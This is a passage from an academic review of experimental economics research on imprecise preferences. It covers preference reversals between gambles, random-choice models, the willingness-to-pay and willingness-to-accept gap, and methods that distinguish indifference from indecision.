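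The procedure may explain some of the difference. Collins and James had participants state a single chance of $80 for which they would exchange the bet, whereas Butler and Loomes moved people through a series of comparisons. The proportion of people who prefer each bet also matters, since only someone who chooses the $-bet can make a counter-reversal. If changes like these can remove the asymmetry, the permissible range alone doesn't determine it.

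### Noise depends on the comparison

The ranges that Butler and Loomes measured suggested that the $-bet had a larger error than the P-bet against sure sums but a smaller one against chances of A$160. Many economists model random choice by giving each gamble a true value plus a random error that belongs to that gamble. Their models can't produce this pattern, because whichever bet had the larger error would have it in both comparisons. People reported the ranges without payment, so a sceptic could dismiss them. Butler and colleagues therefore tested for the pattern with choices for real money.

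The participants were 138 students at the University of East Anglia. The $-bet was a 25% chance of £40. The P-bet was a 90% chance of £10 for half of the students and a 65% chance of £10 for the other half. Each student chose between each bet and each of four sure sums, from £4 to £10, and between each bet and each of four chances of winning £60, from 10% to 25%. They made each of these choices three times, in separate parts of the session, and chose between the two bets four times. One randomly selected choice determined each student's payment.

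As the alternative to a bet improves, a person goes from always choosing the bet to never choosing it. The noisier their judgement of the bet, the more gradual the change. If the noise comes from the bet itself, the bet that shows the more gradual change against sure sums should also show it against chances of £60. Butler and colleagues found instead that choices of the $-bet fell away more gradually than choices of either P-bet when the alternatives were sure sums, but less gradually when they were chances of £60.

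These patterns come from totals, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions are too few to trace a curve for each person. They therefore compared how the gap between the two bets changed for each student from a poor alternative to a better one. This change differed between the two sets of alternatives in the same direction as in the totals for 101 of the 138 students, and in the opposite direction for 19. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

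The result doesn't fit well with the simplest fixed-value view, in which each gamble has its own value and error. It also supports Cubitt and colleagues' caution about treating imprecision as a property of the gamble. People are less sure how to compare a gamble with some things than with others, and they seem to find the comparison easier when the alternative resembles the gamble. For example, a 90% chance of £10 is nearly a sure sum, and a 25% chance of £40 is more like a small chance of £60.

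### Random choice without doubt

None of this requires people to feel unsure. In Butler and colleagues' calculations, two models of random choice reproduce the pattern without mentioning doubt.

The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy proposed one of them. It starts from the best gamble that is plainly worse than both options, or no better than either, which we can call W. What matters is how much better each option is than W. In the simplest version, if V is the expected utility of a gamble, the probability of choosing A over B is

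(V(A) − V(W)) ÷ [(V(A) − V(W)) + (V(B) − V(W))].

Suppose a person who cares only about average payouts faces Butler and Loomes's bets. When this person compares the $-bet with a sure A$24, W is a 25% chance of A$24, worth A$6. The $-bet is A$14 better than W and the sure sum is A$18 better, so the person chooses the $-bet with probability 14/(14 + 18), or 44%. When the person compares the P-bet with a sure A$24, W is the P-bet itself. The P-bet is therefore no better than W, and the person never chooses it. The value the person states for a bet is then like a random draw that follows these probabilities, so the person has a 44% chance of valuing the $-bet above A$24 and no chance of valuing the P-bet that highly.

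Like MacCrimmon and Smith, Blavatskyy relies on people's refusal to choose plainly worse options, but his model gives exact probabilities, so researchers can test the rates it predicts. Collins and James fitted it to each of their participants. When participants valued bets as chances of winning $80, the model predicted standard reversals in 15.6% of cases and counter-reversals in 16.5%, almost exactly the rates observed. When they valued bets in money, it predicted 20.6% and 20.3%, but the observed rates were 45.0% and 2.7%. The model can explain a good deal of inconsistency when people answer with chances, but when fitted to these data it explains almost none of the classic asymmetry.

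Random preference theorists assume instead that a person's attitude to risk varies a little from one decision to the next, and that each decision follows from the person's attitude at the time. Suppose the utility of x dollars is x^r, and r is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. A low r means the person is cautious. The two bets would then have the following values.

| r | $-bet in money | P-bet in money | $-bet as a chance of A$160 | P-bet as a chance of A$160 |
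|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A$5.00 | A$11.76 | 17.7% | 27.1% |
| 1 | A$20.00 | A$16.80 | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 1.5 | A$31.75 | A$18.92 | 8.8% | 4.1% |

The values of the $-bet are more spread out than those of the P-bet when measured in money, and less spread out when measured in probability. Butler and Loomes found the same pattern in the ranges people reported. Yet this person has exact preferences at every moment, so it is hard to tell reported doubt from random preference by comparing how spread out the values of the two bets are.

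The example also shows that a difference in width explains little by itself. The person chooses the P-bet only when r is 0.5, which is a third of the time. If each choice and valuation uses a fresh value of r, the person prices the $-bet higher two thirds of the time. Standard reversals and counter-reversals then each have a probability of 2/9 when the bets are valued in money. The wide spread of the $-bet's values therefore produces no asymmetry in money, where real people show the strongest asymmetry. When the bets are valued in probability, counter-reversals are more common than standard reversals, at about 30% against 19%.

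Braga found other assumptions about how attitudes vary that would match the observed reversals, but considered them hard to justify. Butler and colleagues also tried a model by Nathaniel Wilcox, in which choices become noisier as the gap between the best and worst prizes on offer widens. It explains the results for choices between a bet and a sure sum, where the gap is £40 for the $-bet and £10 for the P-bet. When the alternative is a chance of £60, the gap is £60 for both bets, so the model can't explain why choices involving the P-bet were noisier than those involving the $-bet.

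### Vague odds

In *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception*, Bayrak and Hey attribute reversals to a vague sense of the odds. People may know that a bet has a 25% chance of winning but perceive that chance only vaguely, as if it were somewhere between 20% and 30%. To someone who cares only about average payouts, the $-bet would then be worth between A$16 and A$24. If the same person perceived the P-bet's 70% chance as somewhere between 65% and 75%, that bet would be worth between A$15.60 and A$18. The same vagueness about the odds makes the $-bet's value less precise because its prize is A$80, compared with A$24 for the P-bet.

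This gives a reason for the imprecision that MacCrimmon and Smith assume. It also explains, without referring to the permissible range, why the $-bet has the wider range in money. But equal vagueness about the two bets' chances gives the wrong result when the bets are valued in probability. Dividing the values above by A$160 gives the equivalent chances of winning A$160: 10% to 15% for the $-bet and 9.75% to 11.25% for the P-bet. The $-bet's range is still wider, whereas Butler and Loomes found a wider range for the P-bet. For the P-bet's range to be wider, people would have to be more than three times as vague about a 70% chance as about a 25% chance. Vagueness about the chance of A$160 itself would widen both ranges, but would not obviously widen the P-bet's more.

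Vague odds also can't explain why people are unsure how much they value things that don't involve chance. Around half of Bayrak and Kriström's participants stated a range for ordinary goods such as chocolate and soft drinks. Doubt about probabilities may make people's valuations of gambles less precise, but it evidently isn't the only source of imprecision.

### Prices that choices do not support

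The accounts so far attribute reversals to the bets or to how people judge them. Collins and James put more weight on the form of the answer. In one part of their experiment, participants started with an amount of cash and stated what chance of winning a bet's prize would make them give up the cash. Reversals of either kind occurred in 27% of cases, compared with 48% when participants stated a sum of money for a bet. The two figures are not fully comparable, because each pair of bets in the first task allowed only one kind of reversal. Still, Blavatskyy's model failed only when answers were in money, and together these results suggest that asking for a sum of money adds reversals that randomness can't explain.

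Collins and James also recorded how often people valued a bet more highly than one with the same prize and a better chance of winning. Participants made this mistake least often when they stated sums of money, even though that task produced the most reversals, so fewer reversals did not mean more careful answers. Participants' attitudes to risk in one task did not predict their attitudes in another, but people whose answers were noisy in one task tended to give noisy answers in the others. It seems that each person has a characteristic amount of noise, which produces a different pattern under each elicitation procedure.

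Loomes and Pogrebna separated choosing from pricing more directly. Their 184 participants chose between the two bets, and also chose repeatedly between each bet and sure sums of money. The sum at which a participant would take the bet half the time serves as a certainty equivalent that the participant didn't have to state. With these inferred values, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them standard. With the values that the same people stated, there were 117 standard reversals and one counter-reversal.

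The small number of reversals in the first comparison counts against some theorists' view that reversals come from intransitive preferences. People might prefer the $-bet to £8, £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Their prices would then accurately reflect a circular preference. If this were the main cause, it should also show up in the values inferred from choices. An earlier experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, with 101 people and less extreme bets, gave a similar result, with nine standard reversals and one counter-reversal. This imbalance may reflect some real intransitivity, but far too little to explain the usual rate of reversals.

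Most of the difference came from the price of the $-bet. Its inferred value averaged £6.55, but its stated value averaged £18.32. For the P-bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87. People stated values by moving a slider that always began at zero, so its starting position can't explain the high stated values. The instructions also avoided mentioning buying or selling. This matters because, as Butler and Loomes note, a recent version of prospect theory can explain standard reversals when people state selling prices but not buying prices.

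Jerome Busemeyer and Joseph Johnson have suggested that people might price a bet by starting with some sum, comparing it with the bet, and adjusting it until they can no longer tell which they prefer. Someone who starts high will stop near the top of their imprecision range, and someone who starts low will stop near the bottom. In one version, the search starts halfway between the bet's two payoffs, at £25 for Loomes and Pogrebna's $-bet and £6 for their P-bet. This supplies the assumption about where in the range a price falls, which MacCrimmon and Smith left out. But this version implies that people should underprice the P-bet, and they overpriced it slightly. Starting from the top prize would solve that problem and is closer to what Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed.

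Either version implies that people whose choices show that they value a bet highly should also state high prices for it. The relation was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for the $-bet and 0.31 for the P-bet. But people who named a high price for one $-bet almost always named a high price for another (a correlation of 0.92), so the prices were not just noise. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that people use different mental processes for pricing and choosing, each fairly consistent in itself. This supports the constructed-value view more than it supports imprecision.

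The data also cast doubt on the claim that elicitation procedures move answers only within the imprecision range. When the alternative was a sure £11, people chose the $-bet in only 15% of decisions, yet its average stated value was £18.32. Many people must have stated a price well above sums they usually preferred to the bet. Also, 85 participants chose the P-bet on all eight occasions but valued the $-bet above £12, the most the P-bet could pay. Blavatskyy's model does not allow such extreme reversals for these bets.

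The imprecision account allows these reversals only if people were unsure which bet they preferred, even though they chose the same one eight times out of eight. Suppose one of the 85 valued the $-bet at £15. A sure £15 is plainly better than the P-bet, so if this person were also sure of preferring the P-bet to the $-bet, they would have to be sure of preferring £15 to the $-bet. Their valuation would then lie outside their imprecision range, which the account rules out. A person can lean consistently one way without feeling sure, but Loomes and Pogrebna did not ask their participants how sure they were.

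## Do measured ranges predict how people behave?

Cubitt and colleagues asked participants how sure they were, so their experiment can test whether reported doubt predicts other behavior. If people mark the "not sure" column only because it is there, the width of their ranges should depend on little besides the layout of the response table.

Cubitt and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Nottingham with 82 people, and dropped three whose answers they could not interpret. They used 33 gambles and repeated 14 of them, which made 47 response tables. That would have been too many for one person, so about half the participants valued one set of gambles and the rest valued another. Everyone spent about 15 minutes on unrelated tasks halfway through, and the repeats came at the end.

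### Which gambles leave people unsure

Each of the five gambles in one series had a 40% chance of paying the higher prize and an average payout of £15.60, but the gap between the two prizes grew from one gamble to the next.

| Prizes | Permissible range | Average width of imprecision range | Width as a share of permissible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18 or £14 | £4.00 | £1.00 | 25% |
| £19.50 or £13 | £6.50 | £1.66 | 26% |
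| £21 or £12 | £9.00 | £2.23 | 25% |
| £24 or £10 | £14.00 | £3.82 | 27% |
| £30 or £6 | £24.00 | £6.55 | 27% |

The width of the range depended much less on the size of the prizes than on the gap between them. In another series, the prizes fell from £40 and £22 to £20 and £2, always £18 apart, and the average width stayed between £3.63 and £4.74.

These results could still be an artefact of the response tables, which listed sums in steps of 50p. The table for prizes of £14 and £18 had 9 rows, and the one for £6 and £30 had 49. Someone who marked about a quarter of the rows in every table, without thinking about the gamble, would produce the same pattern.

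The gambles with fixed prizes are more informative because their tables all had the same number of rows. For a gamble paying £22.50 or nothing, the average range was £5.40 wide when the chance of winning was 75%, but £2.80 at 99% and £3.94 at 5%. Across the series with fixed prizes, people's ranges covered about 15% of the permissible range when one outcome was nearly certain and about 25% when the gamble was furthest from certainty. Across all the gambles, a simple measure of distance from certainty accounted for 75% of the variation in this share. This pattern would not appear if people had filled a fixed part of the page.

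The 15% is hard to interpret, though. A 99% chance of £22.50 is almost a sure £22.50, yet the average participant was unsure over a range of £2.80. Some people may worry a good deal about the remaining 1%, but others may have marked a few rows as unsure out of habit. A table for a guaranteed £22.50 would have helped separate these explanations, because nobody has reason to doubt that £22.50 is better than £20. Cubitt and colleagues collected no answers for guaranteed sums because they expected no imprecision there.

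They also found that the average switch point differed significantly from the average midpoint of the range for 11 of the 33 gambles, and was lower in 10 of these. When one outcome was very likely, people tended to switch nearer to it. With a 20% chance of £30, for example, the switch point averaged £8.06 and the midpoint £9.05. This tendency would not help MacCrimmon and Smith's model explain standard reversals, which require high prices for bets with a low chance of winning. It fits better with Loomes and Pogrebna's finding that people place very high values on the $-bet when they state a price but not when they choose.

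### Valuing the same gamble twice

When people valued a gamble for the second time, the average width of their ranges changed by only about 0.5%. Of the 14 repeated gambles, seven had wider ranges on average and seven had narrower ones, and only one change was statistically significant. Cubitt and colleagues think it implausible that people simply remembered their earlier answers, because they did many tasks in between.

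People's switch points moved more for some gambles than for others. For each repeated gamble, Cubitt and colleagues calculated how much the changes in switch point varied among participants. The changes varied more for gambles with wider average ranges, and average width accounted for 82% of the differences between gambles in this variability. The relationship is very close, but it rests on 14 averages, and part of it is almost inevitable because prizes as close as £14 and £18 leave little room for either a wide range or a large change in switch point.

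A further analysis used individual answers and controlled for each gamble's prizes and probabilities. For every extra £1 of range width, the switch point changed by about 11p more. This relationship was statistically significant, but width and the gamble's features together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far switch points moved. A person's range therefore only weakly predicts how much their next valuation will differ.

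Even so, this is the best evidence that the ranges reflect real doubt. Someone who has an exact value and marks a few rows as unsure just to be helpful has no reason to give more variable valuations than someone who marks none. The result doesn't show what causes the doubt. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that people may say they are unsure because they realise they might choose differently another time. Alternatively, people may lack good grounds for either answer, much as someone can be unsure who governs a foreign country without expecting to name a different person each day.

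### Independence and betweenness

Butler and Loomes made a more ambitious claim for imprecision. They argued that it could explain why people break two rules of expected utility theory. One of these rules, independence, is that mixing both options with the same third possibility should not change which one a person prefers. Suppose someone prefers a sure £22.50 to an 80% chance of £30. Now suppose that whichever option they pick will go ahead only with a 25% chance, and that otherwise they get nothing. The choice is then between a 25% chance of £22.50 and a 20% chance of £30. If u is utility and u(£0) is set at zero, the theory compares

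u(£22.50) with 0.8 × u(£30), and then 0.25 × u(£22.50) with 0.2 × u(£30).

The chances of winning in the second comparison are a quarter of those in the first, so the preference should stay the same. Cubitt and colleagues included these gambles and inferred preferences from people's switch points. In the first comparison 79% of participants preferred the safer option, but in the second only 31% did.

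Betweenness is the rule that a random mixture of two gambles should never be better than both or worse than both. It follows from independence, but researchers test it separately because some theories keep betweenness and drop independence.

Butler and Loomes worked with gambles on three prizes: $40, $20 and nothing. Each gamble is a point in a triangle, with the chance of winning nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of winning $40 on the vertical axis. If a person finds two gambles equally good, the line joining them slopes upwards, because a greater chance of nothing has to come with a greater chance of $40. The slope is how many percentage points the chance of $40 must rise to make up for a rise of one percentage point in the chance of nothing. Someone who cares only about average payouts has a slope of 1, and a more cautious person has a steeper one. Expected utility theory implies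 that each person's slope is the same everywhere in the triangle.

Take the respondent from their earlier illustration, who compared an 80% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing with alternatives paying $40 or $20, and was unsure when the alternative's chance of $40 was between 10% and 60%. If she settles in the middle, at 35%, the slope between the two gambles is

(80 − 35) ÷ (20 − 0) = 2.25.

She then considers a poorer gamble, with a 20% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. This time she is unsure when the alternative is between a 30% and an 80% chance of $20. The middle is a 55% chance of $20, which leaves a 45% chance of nothing, so the slope is

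(20 − 0) ÷ (80 − 45) = 0.57.

She is cautious about the good gamble and takes risks with the poor one, which breaks independence. Butler and Loomes explain the position of her ranges as they explained preference reversals, by how much room there is on each side. The alternative with the same average payout as the good gamble offers a 60% chance of $40 and otherwise $20. Four fifths of the permissible range is worse than this, so most of the answers she could give would look cautious. For the poor gamble, the matching alternative is a 40% chance of $20. Four fifths of the permissible range is better than this, so most of the answers would look like a taste for risk. She might settle anywhere in her range, so the slope could be from 1 to 3.5 for the good gamble and from 0.33 to 2 for the poor one. This means she will sometimes show the opposite pattern, but less often.

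Their 89 participants behaved much like this. Among the 45 whose largest prize was $40, the average slope fell from 3.25 for the good gamble to 0.68 for the poor one. For the other 44, whose largest prize was $60, it fell from 2.89 to 0.56. Their choices for real money followed the same pattern. Only 11 of the 45 chose an 80% chance of $40 over a gamble that paid $40 with a 30% chance and $20 otherwise. When the choice was between a 20% chance of $40 and a 28% chance of $20, which expected utility theory treats as the same problem on a smaller scale, 36 chose the chance of $40.

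The betweenness example compares a risky gamble with a 60% chance of $60 and a safer one with a 90% chance of $20, both otherwise paying nothing. If a random draw selects the risky gamble one time in three and the safer one otherwise, the resulting mixture has a 20% chance of $60, a 60% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Under betweenness, people should prefer the mixture to the safer gamble if they prefer the risky gamble to the safer one, and only then. However, 21 of the 44 people chose the risky gamble over the safer one, while 32 chose the mixture over the safer one. The room in the permissible range can explain this too, because three quarters of the mixture's permissible range is better than the safer gamble. The ranges people reported shifted in the expected direction. The mixture's reported range began 33% of the way up its permissible range, compared with 25% to 30% for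 the four gambles that paid either $60 or nothing.

Butler and Loomes acknowledge that other theories can explain these patterns without imprecision. In rank-dependent theories, for example, people give a probability more or less weight according to how its prize ranks among the others. Butler and Loomes prefer imprecision as an explanation because it is psychologically simpler and accounts for both kinds of preference reversal.

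### Why averages can mislead

The slopes in this explanation depend on where people's answers fall within the permissible range, not on the width of the imprecision range. In the $40 version, the average answer for each of the four gambles that paid either $40 or nothing was between 29% and 37% of the way up the permissible range. Someone with no imprecision who always settled a third of the way up would have a slope of 3.33 for the good gamble and 0.60 for the poor one, close to the observed averages of 3.25 and 0.68.

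The averages would therefore look the same if people had exact preferences that don't follow expected utility theory, and any doubt about those preferences didn't affect their choices. Butler and Loomes would reply that people have little reason to use the ends of the permissible range as a guide unless they are unsure of their preferences. If so, people with wider ranges of uncertainty should violate expected utility theory more often. Butler and Loomes analysed only group averages, so they couldn't check this.

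Cubitt and colleagues had each person's ranges as well as their valuations, so they could test whether the ranges predicted behaviour. They arranged the gambles in series of pairs, each with a safer and a riskier option, so that a person who followed independence would have the same preference in every pair. For each step from one pair to the next, they tested whether people with wider ranges were more likely to change their preference. They measured each person's imprecision in three ways: the average width of the ranges over all the gambles, the average over the four gambles in the two pairs, and the largest of those four widths.

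Two of the resulting 24 tests were significant at the 5% level, both for the same step, and about one would be significant by chance. Almost 90% of the participants broke the betweenness rule somewhere in the series, but only one of nine tests showed a link between breaking it and the width of people's ranges. In that test, people with wider ranges broke the rule less often.

An example with two invented people shows how the pattern in the averages can hold without a link at the individual level. Marta's ranges are 5 percentage points wide and Ben's are 40, but both settle a third of the way up the permissible range, so they violate independence to the same extent. Their average range is 22.5 points wide and lies in the part of the permissible range where Butler and Loomes would expect it. A researcher who saw only averages might therefore conclude that imprecision caused the violations,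 even though Marta's and Ben's behaviour depends only on the position of their ranges.

Cubitt and colleagues had only about 40 people in each comparison, so a modest link between range width and behaviour could easily have been missed. In the one test that found a link using the average of the four widths, an extra £1 of width raised the odds of a changed preference by about 32%, and an increase of much less than 30% would not have been significant. They also measured both ranges and violations in money, whereas Butler and Loomes used probabilities. Using the same elicitation procedure for both measures made the comparison fair within the experiment, but it leaves open whether doubt on a probability scale would predict violations in direct choices. Still, on present evidence, imprecision is unlikely to be a general explanation of why people depart from expected utility theory.

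### Buying and selling prices

Imprecision may more naturally help explain another old puzzle. People's willingness to accept (the least they would take to give something up) is usually well above their willingness to pay (the most they would give to obtain it). Caution about an uncertain value could produce this gap, as the lottery-ticket prices in Bayrak and Kriström's experiment suggested. If Marta is cautious, she will pay no more than £20 for her gamble, the lower limit of her range, and sell it for no less than £28, the upper limit. The usual rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

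*On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* defines the imprecision range as the gap between the most a person would pay for a good and the least they would accept to give it up. On this definition, a person strictly prefers one good to another only if they would pay more for the first than they would accept for the second. The theory is tidy, but it counts any gap as imprecision, whatever the source, so testing whether imprecision causes the gap requires a separate measure of people's doubt.

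Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994), in *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, measured such ranges with the numbered disc described earlier. They asked people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of a non-fatal road injury and how much they would accept for an equivalent increase. If caution within a single range explained the whole gap between these amounts, the most a person might conceivably pay would be at least as high as the least they might conceivably accept. But the least people would accept was often higher than the most they would pay. Although respondents were significantly imprecise, this could explain at most part of the gap. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Morrison as also finding little evidence for the imprecision explanation.

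Economists returned to the question when the case for loss aversion weakened. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) ran four surveys with 4,000 American adults, with real money at stake. They found the usual gap between selling and buying prices for lotteries, but little evidence that people with a larger gap were more averse to losses. People's buying and selling prices were also uncorrelated.

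This last result is difficult for a simple imprecision account as well. If people buy at the lower limit of their range and sell at the upper limit, and m and w are the midpoint and width of each person's range, then

covariance of buying and selling prices = variance of m − ¼ × variance of w.

The two prices are uncorrelated only if the standard deviation of widths across people is twice that of midpoints. In Cubitt and colleagues' experiment, widths varied less than this for 32 of the 33 gambles, so caution alone should have produced a positive correlation.

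Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, allow for both explanations and measure how much each contributes. They remove the effect of ownership by asking people the price at which they would issue a lottery ticket, rather than the price at which they would sell one they already have. The issuer receives the price and must pay out if the ticket wins. Buyers and issuers both start without a ticket, so any gap between their prices can't come from attachment to something they own.

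One of their examples, put into pounds, concerns a ticket that pays £10 if one of two evenly matched teams wins. A person is certain to buy the ticket at £2.39 or less and certain not to buy it at £4.05 or more. They are certain not to issue it at £5.95 or less and certain to issue it at £7.61 or more. The gap between the buying price and the issuing price is £7.61 − £2.39 = £5.22. The person is unsure about buying over £1.66 of this gap and unsure about issuing over another £1.66, so by this count imprecision makes up 64% of it. Between £4.05 and £5.95, the person is certain to refuse both sides of the bet, which Lewandowski and colleagues attribute to loss aversion.

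That may count the same doubt twice. If the person is unsure how likely the team is to win, a higher estimate would raise both the price they would pay for the ticket and the price they would demand to issue it. Settling on one estimate would therefore move both prices in the same direction and reduce the gap by only £1.66, or 32%. If the person is unsure how much they would mind losing, settling that could move the two prices towards each other and reduce the gap by the full 64%. Researchers usually don't know which kind of doubt people have, so they can only give a lower and an upper figure.

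In a companion experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues measured these prices with a list of sums and a "not sure" answer. Most people had a gap, and imprecision accounted for 34% to 59% of it, depending on how it was counted. One group had no imprecision, a second had a mixture of imprecision and sure refusals, and for the third, imprecision was the main source of the gap. Many people in the third group had no price at which they were sure they would refuse both sides of the bet, so imprecision could account for their whole gap. These differences between people may help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

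Lewandowski and colleagues also report that people with larger gaps had more of the sure refusals that the researchers treat as loss aversion. This seems to conflict with Chapman and colleagues, but some correlation is expected because the sure refusals are part of the gap. Lewandowski and colleagues define the buying price as the highest sum that a person would *certainly* pay, which makes it a cautious measure. In most experiments people have to name a single price, and some will go beyond what they are certain about. To the extent that they do, imprecision explains less of the gap than these percentages suggest.

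## How can imprecision be told apart from indifference?

When Marta says she is not sure whether she prefers her gamble to £24, she could mean that the two are equally good and she doesn't mind which she gets. Her value for the gamble would then be exactly £24, with no imprecision range. A single choice can't distinguish indifference from imprecision, because an indifferent person and an undecided one might both pick at random. But they should react differently when one of the options gets slightly better.

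### The small-improvement test

Suppose a researcher raises the money from £24 to £25. If Marta was indifferent, she must now prefer the money, because £25 is better than £24 and £24 was exactly as good as the gamble. If she is still unsure, she was not indifferent at £24. Philosophers use this reasoning to argue about whether values can be incomparable, but researchers can also use it to measure the imprecision range.

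Marta's range runs from £20 to £28. Starting from £24, the money has to rise by £4 before she is sure she prefers it, and fall by £4 before she is sure she prefers the gamble. Starting from £22, it has to rise by £6 or fall by £2. From any sum c inside the range, the two changes add up to the width:

(U − c) + (c − L) = U − L = £8.

A researcher who tries only a bonus finds the distance to the upper limit, which is a minimum for the width.

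The bonus has to be big enough to matter. If Marta ignores pennies, raising the offer from £24 to £24.01 won't make her prefer the money, even if she is indifferent between £24 and the gamble. A researcher can check that she prefers £25 to £24, but she might notice the extra pound when comparing two sums of money and overlook it when comparing money with a gamble. Her indifference would then be intransitive, and she could fail the test without being undecided. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions of rationality under which such a test reveals incomplete preferences. They add that failing it need not make rational choice impossible, and that failure is arguably a problem only for someone with complete preferences. Such a person would have to prefer £25 to £24 and be indifferent between £24 and the gamble, yet not prefer £25 to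 the gamble.

Mandler (2025) expresses the same distinction in terms of trades. A person is indifferent between two options if everything better than one is also better than the other, and everything worse than one is also worse than the other. Swapping one for the other can then never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. Marta's gamble and £27 don't meet this condition. She might swap £27 for the gamble, and then the gamble for £22, without being sure that either trade is bad, even though she loses £5 overall.

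### Three options and no questions about doubt

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices alone may be enough to tell imprecision from indifference. Their method uses all the options a person would be willing to take from a set. The table applies it to Marta's gamble, £24 and £25.

| Options on offer | Would take, if indifferent between the gamble and £24 | Would take, if undecided |
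|---|---|---|
| Gamble, £24 | Either | Either |
| £24, £25 | £25 | £25 |
| Gamble, £25 | £25 | Either |
| Gamble, £24, £25 | £25 | Gamble or £25 |

If Marta is undecided, her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if she would take either of two options when offered just those two, she must accept both or neither from any larger set. In the last row, she would take the gamble but not £24. Eliaz and Ok relax the axiom. Under their version, she must accept £24 from a larger set only if, for every option she accepts from that set, she would sometimes take £24 when that option is available. She would never take £24 when £25 is available, so she may turn it down.

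Therefore, when she would accept either of two options, she is indifferent between them if she treats them alike whatever else is on offer. If adding some third option would make her reject one but not the other, she is undecided. She is undecided between £24 and the gamble because, if £25 were also on offer, she would reject £24 but still accept the gamble.

Imprecision is hard to tell apart from indifference because researchers usually see only the option a person picks, not every option they would have accepted. Georgios Gerasimou addresses this in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) by letting people select several options. The choices of more than half of his participants were a good fit for either ordinary utility maximisation or one of two models of incomplete preference. The problem is harder with data such as shop records, where the researcher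 does not control what was on offer. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that checking for incomplete preferences is then computationally hard and may require infinite data.

### Paying to put off a choice

Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that if people can be indecisive, their choices don't straightforwardly reveal what they prefer. He proposed adding a small gain for committing now, so that someone who was merely indifferent would not wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) applied this in *Are preferences complete?*, using lotteries and sums of cash.

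*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes Danan and Ziegelmeyer's design. Under it, Marta could commit to the gamble with 50p added to its prizes, commit to £24.50, or wait a week and then choose between the original gamble and £24. If she is indifferent between the gamble and £24, waiting gets her something worth £24, so she should take the £24.50. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a preference as incomplete when someone chose to wait rather than take either improved option, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

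But Marta might also wait a week because she could learn by then whether she needs the cash, or because she expects her attitude to risk to change. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) lists unstable preferences, a liking for flexibility or randomisation, and costly learning as possible reasons for such delays. The bonus rules out indifference, but Marta could still have a definite preference today and a reason to keep her options open.

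Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed some of these reasons. They showed people all 26 sets of two to five headsets that can be made from five similarly priced models. One group had to pick a headset each time, and the other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one randomly selected set, and one person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that set paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Those who switched from an earlier pick paid more.

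Of the 154 people who could defer, 54 did so at least once, and those 54 deferred at nearly half of the sets on average. In the first experiment they could try out the headsets before the final choice, while in the second they learned nothing new. If people deferred mainly to get information, they should have deferred more often in the first, but the average was 3.8 sets in the first and 4.8 in the second. However, the lower price in the second could have hidden some effect of information.

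An indifferent person has no reason to pay even 50p to defer, but deferring in the second experiment cost only about half a penny on average, because each set had a 1 in 26 chance of counting and the person had a 1 in 4 chance of winning. Someone might spend that to avoid the effort of comparing headsets. Eight people deferred on all or nearly all of the sets, which suggests they were avoiding the task. But if effort were the usual reason, people should have deferred more often when the sets were larger, and they did not.

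The exclusions are more troubling. The first experiment included sets with just one headset, which left nothing to compare, so deferring could only cost money. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who deferred at least once on these sets, and kept 86 in the group that could defer. They report that including these people doesn't change the main results, but so many pointless deferrals suggest that people also deferred for reasons unrelated to indecision. The second experiment had no one-headset sets, so it could not identify people who did this.

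Costa-Gomes and colleagues also expected that people who could defer would contradict themselves less, since they could skip the comparisons they were unsure about. In this group, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of the difference is because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After correcting for how often random choices would be consistent, the figures are 61% and 57%. A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Among people who could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%.

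### Accepting a coin flip

Someone who follows expected utility theory accepts a coin flip between two options only if the options are exactly equally good. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) gave people a series of choices between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents and a lottery with known odds for the same prizes. People could take the bet, take the lottery or leave the decision to a random device. The odds of the lottery improved from one choice to the next.

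An indifferent person could let the random device choose between the bet and the lottery at one set of odds, but should take the lottery as soon as it improves. About half of the participants chose the random device more than once. According to Cettolin and Riedl, neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference can explain these repeated choices. Hedging might explain them, because mixing the bet with the lottery reduces exposure to the unknown odds. Someone with complete preferences who strongly dislikes unknown odds could therefore prefer the mixture to either option, even after the lottery improves slightly.

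In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl asked whether people would pay a small amount for the random device. Of those who had used it repeatedly, about half never paid and about a third always did. Cettolin and Riedl treated those who always paid as having a real taste for randomising and those who never paid as undecided. Refusing to pay is weaker evidence than paying, since someone might like randomising but not enough to cover the price.

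Other researchers have asked people the same question several times. According to Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), many interpret changed answers as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a preference as an attraction that doesn't change over a reasonable time or with irrelevant changes of context. By this definition, changed answers are a sign of incompleteness. But people can also change their answers because they are indifferent or make mistakes.

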